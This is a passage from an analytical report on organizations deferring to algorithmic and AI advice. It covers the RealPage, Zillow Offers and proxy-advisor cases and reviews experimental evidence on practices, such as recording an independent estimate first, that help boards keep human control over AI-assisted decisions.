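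The case for letting AI decide resembles the case for deferring to an accurate advisor. Proponents say that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. They compare it to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives and safety depend on. But Amodei had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

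Leaders at rival companies had publicly rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

On the day Mills's report appeared, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything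 different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its reporting, and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The two sides' stated positions are closer than they seem from the argument, as Castro also observes. Both say people should stay in charge, and both sell systems that take over more and more work. These statements show how company leaders want the public to see them, which is weak evidence of how their products will affect the organizations that use them.

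Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but strategic decisions fall on both sides of it. Estimating an acquisition target's value is a task, while deciding whether the merged company should close a factory that supports a town is closer to governing. An AI system that recommends the acquisition may settle the second question as part of its estimate of cost savings.

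Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries more about people who assume that control will pass to AI than about people who want it to. In a lecture at Harvard, Ball described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will take increasing control of governments and companies. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If executives share that intuition, they have less reason to pay for training, reviews and independent analysis, and their companies will become dependent on AI sooner. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A company's leaders could stop understanding its strategy even if its board never voted to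 give up control.

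## Cases where organizations let an outside system decide

Some organizations have already let a system make most decisions of a certain kind, and three cases have enough public evidence to examine. American landlords set rents with software from RealPage, the property website Zillow bought homes at prices based on its own model, and many investment funds vote their shares as an advisory firm recommends. Nearly all of these decisions were smaller and more frequent than a $400 million acquisition, which makes them less like strategic decisions but easier to study.

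### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use it for nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, accusing it of helping competing landlords align their rents by pooling their confidential data. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes in detail how a supplier can design software so that customers follow its recommendations. RealPage settled before trial, so these remain allegations.

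Each morning, a building's property manager sees a recommended rent for each floor plan. She can accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. According to the complaint, she could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one by one. For each rejection, including a decision to keep the previous day's rent, she had to write a "specific business commentary" citing something the model couldn't account for, such as construction nearby. The rejection then went to a RealPage pricing advisor or to a RealPage-certified revenue manager at the landlord. If a RealPage advisor disagreed with her, the dispute went to her boss.

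Landlords could also let the software accept its own recommendations. By default, this feature accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could alter the limits or turn it off. These limits did not cap the cumulative increase. At 8% a week, a rent of $2,000 could rise to as much as about $2,720 in four weeks without anyone approving an increase, though a manager would probably notice sooner.

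RealPage's training material described "creating enough trust so that over time" clients would let the feature run with very wide limits. The company's advisors learned to persuade reluctant landlords to switch it on with limits of 0%, at which it accepts no changes. After that, they only had to persuade landlords to raise the limits. Changing that setting moved the software from the second delegation tier, where it recommends, to the third, where it acts within limits.

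RealPage (2024) replied in a statement that its customers "always have 100% discretion" to accept or reject recommendations and are never punished for declining them. Both accounts could be true, because they concern different people. A property manager who declined a recommendation faced extra work and perhaps a call to her boss, while the landlord that employed her could change the settings or drop the software. Some landlords wanted it to be hard for managers to refuse. According to the complaint, one client valued the reviews because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion. Executives at such a company had decided to trust the software more than their own staff, which is closer to a formal handover than to a gradual loss of control.

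### What the acceptance rates measure

RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent is within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords accepted between 40% and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. But nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

Other figures vary even more. Multifamily Dive reports that the attorney general of Washington, D.C., accused landlords of following the software's recommendations more than 90% of the time, whereas RealPage said they accepted fewer than 50% for new leases. Yet RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) had called it "common and expected" for customers to follow 80% to 95% of recommendations, and warned that following all of them might be a sign of ineffective use.

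If the strict definition is right, property managers departed from the software's recommendations at least half the time, even though refusing was tedious. The looser definitions suggest more influence, but they can include managers who ignored the advice. Suppose an apartment rents for $2,000, the software recommends $2,060, and the manager keeps the old rent. She has ignored the advice, but her price is only 2.9% below the recommendation, so it counts among the 85%. Rents seldom change much in a day, so many prices would be that close even if nobody read the recommendations.

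The strict definition can also understate the software's influence. If another manager would have charged $1,900 but settles on $2,000 after seeing a recommendation of $2,060, RealPage counts a rejection, although her weight of advice is 0.63. Telling these two managers apart would require a record of the rent each had in mind before seeing the software's figure, and the routine the complaint describes doesn't include one.

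### The cost to renters and the settlement

The recommendations may have benefited the landlords who followed them. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 and found that the software helped managers respond to the market by charging lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. But the landlords' behavior better fit a model in which users of the same software maximize their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this added an average of $25 a month per apartment, across 4.2 million apartments.

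The White House estimate is higher, at $70 a month in buildings that use the algorithms and more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The estimate covers only the effect of coordination, not any benefit from more responsive pricing, so it doesn't show how much the software changed rents overall. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged if they had competed.

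Pilots and doctors who followed wrong advice did worse at their own tasks. But a property manager who checked whether a recommended rent was profitable might have found nothing wrong, because the harm fell on renters and came from many landlords using the same system. Better checking by each landlord would not have prevented that harm.

Landlords regained control of pricing through an antitrust settlement. Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* that a federal judge approved it in May 2026. Under the terms the Department of Justice (2025) proposed, RealPage may not make it harder for customers to reject a price or offer anyone incentives to accept one, and landlords must set their own limits for automatic acceptance. The software may still record why customers rejected prices.

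The settlement also restricts the use of competitors' confidential data. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that an outside monitor will serve for three years and that the judgment expires after seven. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina is continuing its own case, according to WSOC-TV. Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 apartments, settled separately and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports.

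### Zillow Offers

Unlike RealPage's customers, Zillow used its own model and could inspect and change it. The Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* describes Zillow Offers, a home-buying business the company started in 2018. An algorithm predicted what a home would be worth in a few months, and Zillow made the owner a cash offer that allowed for repairs and a small profit.

In February 2021, Zillow began using its Zestimate, the automated valuation on its website, as the initial offer in some markets. Shareholders who later sued the company alleged that this removed pricing experts from that stage. If so, owners saw the price before an employee who could have spotted a problem with the house had reviewed it. Executives could still change how the company priced homes or stop buying them.

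Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, according to a press account quoted by Views by the Bay (2021), a blog. In November it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut about 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its staff. *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* reports that the company had already reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million. Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022), in *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, put the 2021 losses at roughly $500 million.

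An error that would hardly matter to a family could ruin a business with such thin margins. GeekWire cites an analysis of 650 of Zillow's homes, 66% of which were listed for less than Zillow had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. Zillow wanted about $2.8 billion for some 7,000 homes, or about $400,000 each, and 4.5% of that price is about $18,000 per home.

### Whether the model or the executives failed

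Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting for the collapse of Zillow Offers. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he told investors, according to Inman's *Zillow Offers collapse is proof of the Zestimate's inaccuracy* (2021). Fortune (2022) similarly reports that the housing market had overheated by the spring of 2021, the algorithm predicted prices poorly, and Zillow overpaid because it trusted its own inflated estimates. On this view, the company deferred to its model too much.

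Other reports suggest that Zillow deferred too little to its algorithms. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, court documents allege that the algorithms underestimated how fast homes were gaining value, causing Zillow to miss its buying targets. The company had a plan to buy faster called Project Ketchup, which employees took as a pun on catching up with its rival Opendoor. According to the account quoted by Views by the Bay, Zillow offered prices well above its algorithm's and analysts' estimates of market value. Former employees said that many people in the company knew about these added amounts, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*.

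If these allegations are true, executives overrode the model to grow the business, and part of the loss came from ignoring the system's advice. The two explanations could both be right, since Zillow might have added a premium to estimates that were already too high. To separate them, a researcher would need the model's estimate, the analysts' estimate, the offer and the resale price for each home. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the loss the algorithm caused, although people often cite Zillow as a warning against trusting algorithms.

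A model that was accurate on average could also have lost money, because sellers chose which offers to accept. Only about 10% of serious sellers took Zillow's offer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Suppose every home is worth $400,000, and half the offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. The errors average zero, but if owners accept only the high offers, Zillow overpays by $20,000 every time. The pump company runs a similar risk if it bids against rivals, since it is most likely to win when its valuation is too high.

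Zillow might have closed Zillow Offers even with better forecasts, because the business had problems besides pricing. It had paused purchases in October because of a renovation backlog, which the Associated Press article *Zillow to stop home flipping amid pricing unpredictability* attributes to shortages of labor and supplies. The Inquirer reports that Zillow had also come to see itself as something like a "leveraged housing trader", a role that could put the whole firm at risk.

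Executives regained control without a court's intervention, in the same year that home buying sped up. They could do so because homes sell within months, which made the losses appear quickly in the accounts.

### Proxy advisors and automatic voting

Shareholders vote on a company's directors, on executives' pay and sometimes on mergers. A large fund owns shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold their annual meetings in the same few months. Many funds therefore buy voting recommendations from a proxy advisor, usually Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) or Glass Lewis. The advisor can also fill in the fund's votes and submit them unless someone at the fund changes them before the deadline.

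Any fund can overrule its advisor, but doing so takes work and seldom brings the fund much benefit. A fund that votes on ten items at each of 3,000 meetings would need about 15 analysts working full time for a year to spend an hour on each item. If the fund owns 0.1% of a company, its vote would rarely change the outcome, and it would get only 0.1% of the benefit if it did. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on the proxy advisor ISS. Funds with more to gain from their own research relied on ISS less, which suggests that many of the others were choosing reasonably how to use their time.

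Matching votes don't prove deference, because funds may agree with the advisor. Some funds also give the advisor their own voting policy to apply, in which case the advisor is following the fund. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010), Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan controlled for the company features that both funds and advisors care about, and estimated that an ISS recommendation shifts 6% to 10% of the votes in director elections, far less than simple comparisons of votes had suggested.

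Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found a much larger effect on pay votes in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at executives' pay if a company's returns to shareholders were below a cutoff, and so was more likely to recommend voting against it. Malenko and Shen compared companies just above and just below the cutoff, which were nearly alike, and found that a negative recommendation lowered support by about 25 percentage points. If funds had been judging pay for themselves, support should have been about the same in both groups.

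This is the closest real organizations come to the earlier test of asking what a board would have done if the same system had recommended the opposite. It shows that ISS's recommendations changed how many investors voted. Votes on pay were new at most companies then, so funds may have had weaker views of their own on pay than on directors. The result doesn't show whether the recommendations were wrong.

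JPMorgan's asset management business has replaced its outside proxy advisors with an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ, which analyzes data from 3,000 annual meetings starting with the 2026 voting season, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026). JPMorgan says it is the first major investment firm to stop using outside advisors for American votes. Torrenzano's *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026) reports that JPMorgan has more than $7 trillion in client assets and that Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, had called the advisory firms "incompetent".

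The change gives JPMorgan control over the criteria and the data. Its portfolio managers use Proxy IQ's information to guide their votes, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. But they still have to cover thousands of meetings, with little time for each. If they accept Proxy IQ's analysis as readily as other funds accept ISS's, the bank will have changed its advisor without getting more independent judgment from its own people.

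### What the three cases have in common

| | RealPage | Zillow Offers | Proxy advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Daily rents | Prices to offer for homes | Votes at shareholder meetings |
| Who could overrule the system | Property managers, subject to review, and landlords | Pricing staff and executives | Any fund |
| What made overruling costly | Written reasons, one rejection at a time, possible escalation | Pressure to buy quickly | Thousands of votes and little gain from each |
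| How often people overruled it | At least half the time by the strict definition, far less by looser ones | Unknown, but executives reportedly paid well above the model's price | Rarely at more than a quarter of mutual funds |
| Harm | Higher rents, by disputed amounts | Roughly $500 million in losses | No clear evidence either way |
| How control came back | Lawsuit and settlement | Executives closed the business | JPMorgan built its own system; many funds still use advisors |

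In each case, the recommendation took effect unless a person stepped in. RealPage's software could accept its own prices, the Zestimate became Zillow's opening offer, and advisors could submit a fund's votes. With RealPage and in shareholder voting, rejecting a recommendation took more effort than accepting it. The evidence for this is weaker at Zillow, where the main allegation is that executives freely departed from the model.

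Growth targets mattered most at Zillow, where executives wanted to buy more homes quickly. RealPage's advisory clients agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy and to pay leasing agents in ways that supported it. The funds that ISS advised had a deadline but no comparable target. None of the three left a public record of what people would have chosen before they saw the system's answer. Malenko and Shen could estimate the advisor's influence only because ISS happened to use a cutoff.

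The cases partly fit the experiments. Funds that almost always follow their advisor behave much as research on automation bias would predict, but for many of them checking would cost more than it is worth. Property managers rejected recommendations more often than the experiments would suggest, and Zillow's executives may have ignored a model they should have followed.

These cases also can't show how common the pattern is. RealPage became well known because governments sued it, and Zillow because it lost so much money. A landlord whose managers often and profitably overrule the software gives no one a reason to investigate. Companies that routinely compared their managers' decisions with a system's output offer better evidence, because nobody picked them for having failed.

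### When managers' overrides help

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Software produced each forecast, and staff could then adjust it. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help, probably because people made them when they knew something important, such as an upcoming promotion. Small changes often made forecasts worse. Staff were much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

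That evidence suggests that Zillow's reported practice of adding to the model's price was the riskier kind of adjustment. It also offers some support for RealPage's rule that a manager should cite something the model couldn't account for, since this might discourage pointless small changes. But the rule was one-sided, because managers could accept a recommendation without giving a reason.

Local knowledge can be valuable in pricing too. In *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* (2015), Robert Phillips, Serdar Şimşek and Garrett van Ryzin studied a car lender that set a list of interest rates but let local salespeople negotiate. The salespeople's changes raised profit by about 11%, but a well-designed pricing system could have raised it by up to 20% more. A company therefore can't assume that overrides which improved on a crude price list will still help after it upgrades its software.

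Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a system that decided which products to stock. They reported in 2020 that the overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall but raised it for newer products with growing sales, where the system had little history to learn from. A company entering a new market similarly has little history for a system to learn from.

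## What helps at the moment of decision

The overrides that helped at the car parts retailer were mostly on newer products, where the system had little history to go on. A board likewise wants its directors to reject advice when they have good reason to and accept it otherwise. Researchers have tested several practices meant to help people do this as they decide. Making people more suspicious is not enough, because it can reduce how often they accept correct advice as much as it increases how often they reject incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts the stricter standard that people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

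### Recording a view before seeing the advice

A director can write down her own estimate before she opens the AI system's analysis. The analysis then can't influence her estimate, and if the two figures are far apart, she knows that something needs checking. Procedures like this are called cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think.

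Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. In their online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

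| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | AI advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on meals where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, the steps appear to have made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. There was no detectable difference between the three steps, so a short wait may work as well as a written answer.

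Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex. Those who trusted and liked a version more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong. The steps helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others.

A newer experiment isolated the effect of answering before seeing AI advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Two groups saw AI recommendations, half of which contained a plausible error, and one of these groups recorded its own answers first. When the recommendation was misleading, that group was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the group that saw the recommendation first. It also copied the whole misleading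 recommendation less often (25.8% against 46.8%). When the recommendation was right, the two groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

If all errors are equally serious, Yan's averages suggest that recording a view first is worthwhile when more than about 6% of recommendations are wrong. The averages from the meal experiment suggest a threshold closer to 20%. Both figures are rough, but they show why recording a view first could do harm when the advisor is very accurate.

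Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's advice contained no planted errors and it averaged 87% alone, so physicians who relied on it were usually relying on a better answer than their own first one.

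People may also become attached to an answer once they have given it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants solved visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's, after adjusting for which answer was right. The sample was small and the result is only a correlation, but it is a reason for directors to record their estimates privately, since backing down from a figure is probably harder after announcing it to colleagues.

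### Keeping that view from the AI

If a director types her estimate into the chat before asking for the AI's valuation, the AI may repeat her opinion back to her. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of their cases and found a similar effect with physicians. When the physician gave diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

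*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of AI models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model received a case alone, then the same case with a doctor's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Notes from an expert who had listed the correct diagnosis helped every model, though partly because the models repeated what was in the notes.

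Sharing an executive's knowledge can therefore improve the advice, but the answer is no longer an independent second opinion. To get both, she can ask for a valuation first and share her own view afterwards. If she has to share it earlier, she can at least say that she is unsure. In three of the newer models, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes.

### Answering for the reasoning

A director who expects to explain her vote has a reason to read the customer contracts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) tested the effect of accountability in a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who didn't.

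Professional pilots were harder to influence. In the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no detectable difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, but it may also be more common among pilots who are already careful.

A board can hold people accountable for the result of a decision or for how they reached it. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that business students put less extra money into a failing product when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, however, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*,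 2017). People held accountable for their results made more accurate forecasts than those held accountable for their process, though the process group shared knowledge more effectively.

During the tournament, the forecasters learned how their predictions turned out, but a board may wait four years to learn whether an acquisition worked. Until then, it can judge only the process. Judging the process creates paperwork, and people may choose whatever is easiest to defend. If they have to give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation, as RealPage's property managers allegedly did, they have an incentive to accept it, so a board should ask for reasons either way. It should also ask for them in person, since an AI system can write a convincing justification for a director who has read nothing.

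### Arguing the other side

Another practice is to have someone make the strongest case against the recommendation. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared ways for groups of MBA students to work on a strategy case. Groups that used a devil's advocate or debated two opposing plans made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. Structured conflict also did better in a 1989 follow-up with middle and upper-middle managers. In the first experiment, however, the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to keep working together.

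Real dissent may be more useful than assigned dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than an assigned devil's advocate, who could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. If one of the pump company's directors has doubts about the purchase, the board will probably learn more from her than from a colleague whom the chair asks to object.

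An AI model can also play devil's advocate. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) had language models argue against another AI's recommendation during group decisions, and found some evidence that this helped groups rely on the recommendation more appropriately, without much extra work. But a model can write a persuasive case against a good acquisition as easily as against a bad one, so its objections are worth little unless the directors can check them.

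James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, wants to build disagreement into AI advice. "Strategy requires a board of perspectives, not a single recommendation," he writes in *Can AI Do Strategy?*. He argues that models trained to reason well develop something like an internal debate, with more conflict on harder problems. Commercial systems then pick one answer and present it as a polished recommendation, so he thinks the user loses the disagreement that a good executive team would have had.

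Evans supports this with experiments in which people judged whether information was true. With one credible-sounding AI, they felt confident but performed poorly. When the AI openly leaned toward or against their position, they did much better but felt less confident. When two AIs argued from either side of the user's view, people performed better and judged their own accuracy better.

Choosing a strategy differs from judging facts, however, and people who pick among conflicting opinions usually do worse than if they had simply averaged them. Evans's proposal makes most sense where directors have information the system lacks and can use the disagreement to decide what to investigate.

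### Consulting several models

Executives can create some disagreement themselves by asking several AI systems the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied this with 348 crowdworkers in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a date again. For each prediction, they gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

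Three advisors were better than one in two of the three tasks, raising average accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes and the median from 64% to 68% on dates. Five advisors were not detectably better than one in any task.

Agreement among the advisors was persuasive even when they were wrong. In the income task with three advisors, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisors were wrong, and 60% of the time when one advisor disagreed with a wrong majority. With five advisors, a single dissenter also reduced the pressure to conform in two of the tasks, but a three-to-two split left people confused and no more accurate than before. The researchers didn't choose when the advisors would agree, so some of these differences may come from the questions themselves.

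The advisors were small statistical models called decision trees, with explanations written by GPT-4o. All the trees for a task learned from the same 500 cases, and each was right exactly 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three such advisors would be right 78% of the time, and a vote of five would be right 84% of the time. Sharing training data reduces that benefit because the advisors then make some of the same errors.

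The same problem makes agreement between language models less reassuring than it looks. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, about one in 730 unanimous answers is wrong. But suppose all three get the same 5% of questions wrong, perhaps because they were trained on the same mistaken articles, and their other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but about one in 17 unanimous answers is now wrong.

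Different language models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A second model can still catch a slip in arithmetic or a missed clause. To check a belief that is widespread in the training data, the directors need another kind of evidence, such as a call to the target's customers.

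### Letting the advisor decline to answer

An AI advisor could also stay silent when it has little to offer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to such a system. They analyzed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. For roughly half of them, the AI withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two.

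| Participants | Accepted advice from an AI that always advised | Accepted advice from an AI that sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When the AI always advised, they accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, and occasionally withholding advice prevented that decline. The drop among the other participants could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response partly to reduced mental effort, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

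Every recommendation in this experiment was sound, and the AI declined at random. The result is therefore evidence about underreliance among people who think of themselves as experts, which probably includes many executives. It doesn't show that declining helps anyone catch an error.

Some evidence from radiology suggests that choosing when to show AI advice might help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes research on 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although the AI alone outperformed most of them. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposes showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure.

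A system can decline at the right times only if it can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. GPT-4o's forecast ranges for stock returns were too narrow, and a system with that fault would give answers when it should decline to. A well-calibrated system might decline to value most acquisitions, and a supplier has little reason to sell such a product.

### Showing the track record

People can rely on an advisor selectively if they know how often it is right and how often they are right themselves. Garston Liang and colleagues gave participants this information in *Adapting to the Algorithm* (2022). Participants tended to ignore the algorithm on easier problems and use it on harder ones, which is a sensible strategy. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which a model's stated and observed accuracy both affected people's trust, and showing the model's confidence helped people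 trust it to the right degree.

A supplier can easily display a track record, but it is hard to collect one for strategic decisions. Suppose a supplier shows that its system valued 18 of 20 past acquisitions correctly. Even if the supplier picked those cases fairly, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The record also has to cover similar decisions made after the model's training data ended, as the Kickstarter tournament did.

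### Discussion among colleagues

Discussion can correct an individual's mistakes, as it may have done for the peer groups that forecast Nvidia's share price. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live crowd of 5,180 people factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

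Those groups had no AI advisor. In an earlier experiment on predicting reoffending, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that groups followed an AI's recommendations more than individuals did, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In a meta-analysis by Li Lu and colleagues (2012), groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer when the crucial facts were scattered among members than when everyone had all of them. If all nine directors have read the same AI-written report, they may spend the meeting on its contents, and the one who knows that the target's chief engineer is leaving may never mention it. Asking each director first for something that isn't in the report takes a few minutes.

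### Which practices have the best evidence

The table ranks the practices by how well the evidence supports them as a way to improve decisions made with AI advice.

| Practice | Evidence | Main cost | Tested on executives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recording a view first, or another step that forces thought | Several randomized experiments, two of them with deliberately wrong advice | Time, and sometimes less benefit from good advice | No |
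| 2. Arguing the other side | Good evidence from groups without AI, a little with it | Friction, and objections to good plans | On managers, without AI |
| 3. Discussion among colleagues | Good evidence on factual questions, mixed evidence with AI | Meeting time | Yes, but only on one share price |
| 4. Answering for the reasoning | Worked for students but not detectably for pilots | Paperwork and defensive choices | No |
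| 5. Showing the track record | Experiments on simple predictions | Needs many similar cases | No |
| 6. Consulting several models | One experiment, with small statistical models | Pressure to conform, or confusion | No |
| 7. Letting the advisor decline | One experiment, in which all the advice was sound | Good advice withheld | No |

The first practice ranks highest because researchers have tested it directly against wrong AI advice, and in Yan's experiment it did little harm when the advice was right. Its effect on executives is still a guess. They have more at stake than trainee teachers, but they may be more attached to a figure they have written down. The second and third rank above the fourth partly because, unlike the fourth, they have been tried on managers.

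### A valuation with an agreed trigger

A board can combine several of these practices with little effort. Suppose three directors of the pump company are considering another, larger target. Each writes down an estimate of its value without showing the others or the AI system. Their estimates are $400 million, $450 million and $520 million. Then they open the system's analysis, which puts the value at $700 million.

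The board has agreed in advance that if the AI's figure is more than 25% away from the directors' median, someone outside the company must check the valuation before they discuss it. The median is $450 million, so

gap = (700 − 450) / 450 = 56%

This is well above the trigger and far more than the directors differ from each other, since the highest private estimate is only 16% above the median. The outside valuer works from the target's records without seeing any of the four figures. She finds a licensing contract worth $125 million that the directors hadn't known about. She also finds that a second contract of the same value, which the AI had counted, was never signed.

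The board settles on $575 million. Measured from the median, its weight of advice is

(575 − 450) / (700 − 450) = 0.5

The minutes record the directors' private estimates, the AI's valuation and the two contracts that explain the final number. They show that the directors did better than split the difference, even though that would have produced the same figure and the same weight. If the seller wants $550 million, the AI's advice has helped the board see a good deal that its own estimates would have ruled out. If the seller wants $650 million, the check has saved the company from overpaying by $75 million.

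The 25% trigger is a judgment, and no experiment supports that number. A lower trigger would mean paying for more checks that find nothing, while a higher one would let more errors through. At 25%, an AI valuation of $560 million would have passed without a check. The trigger would also have missed any error that the directors shared with the system. If all four figures had relied on the same inflated market report, they might have agreed closely, and nobody would have called the valuer.

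## Standing controls that keep an organization in charge

A valuation trigger protects only one decision, and only if the board remembers to set it. Directors change, meetings run over, and after two good years with an AI advisor, the precautions start to look like a waste of money. A company that wants to keep meaningful control needs rules that apply to every decision, starting with a rule on what the system may decide.

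### Which decisions to delegate

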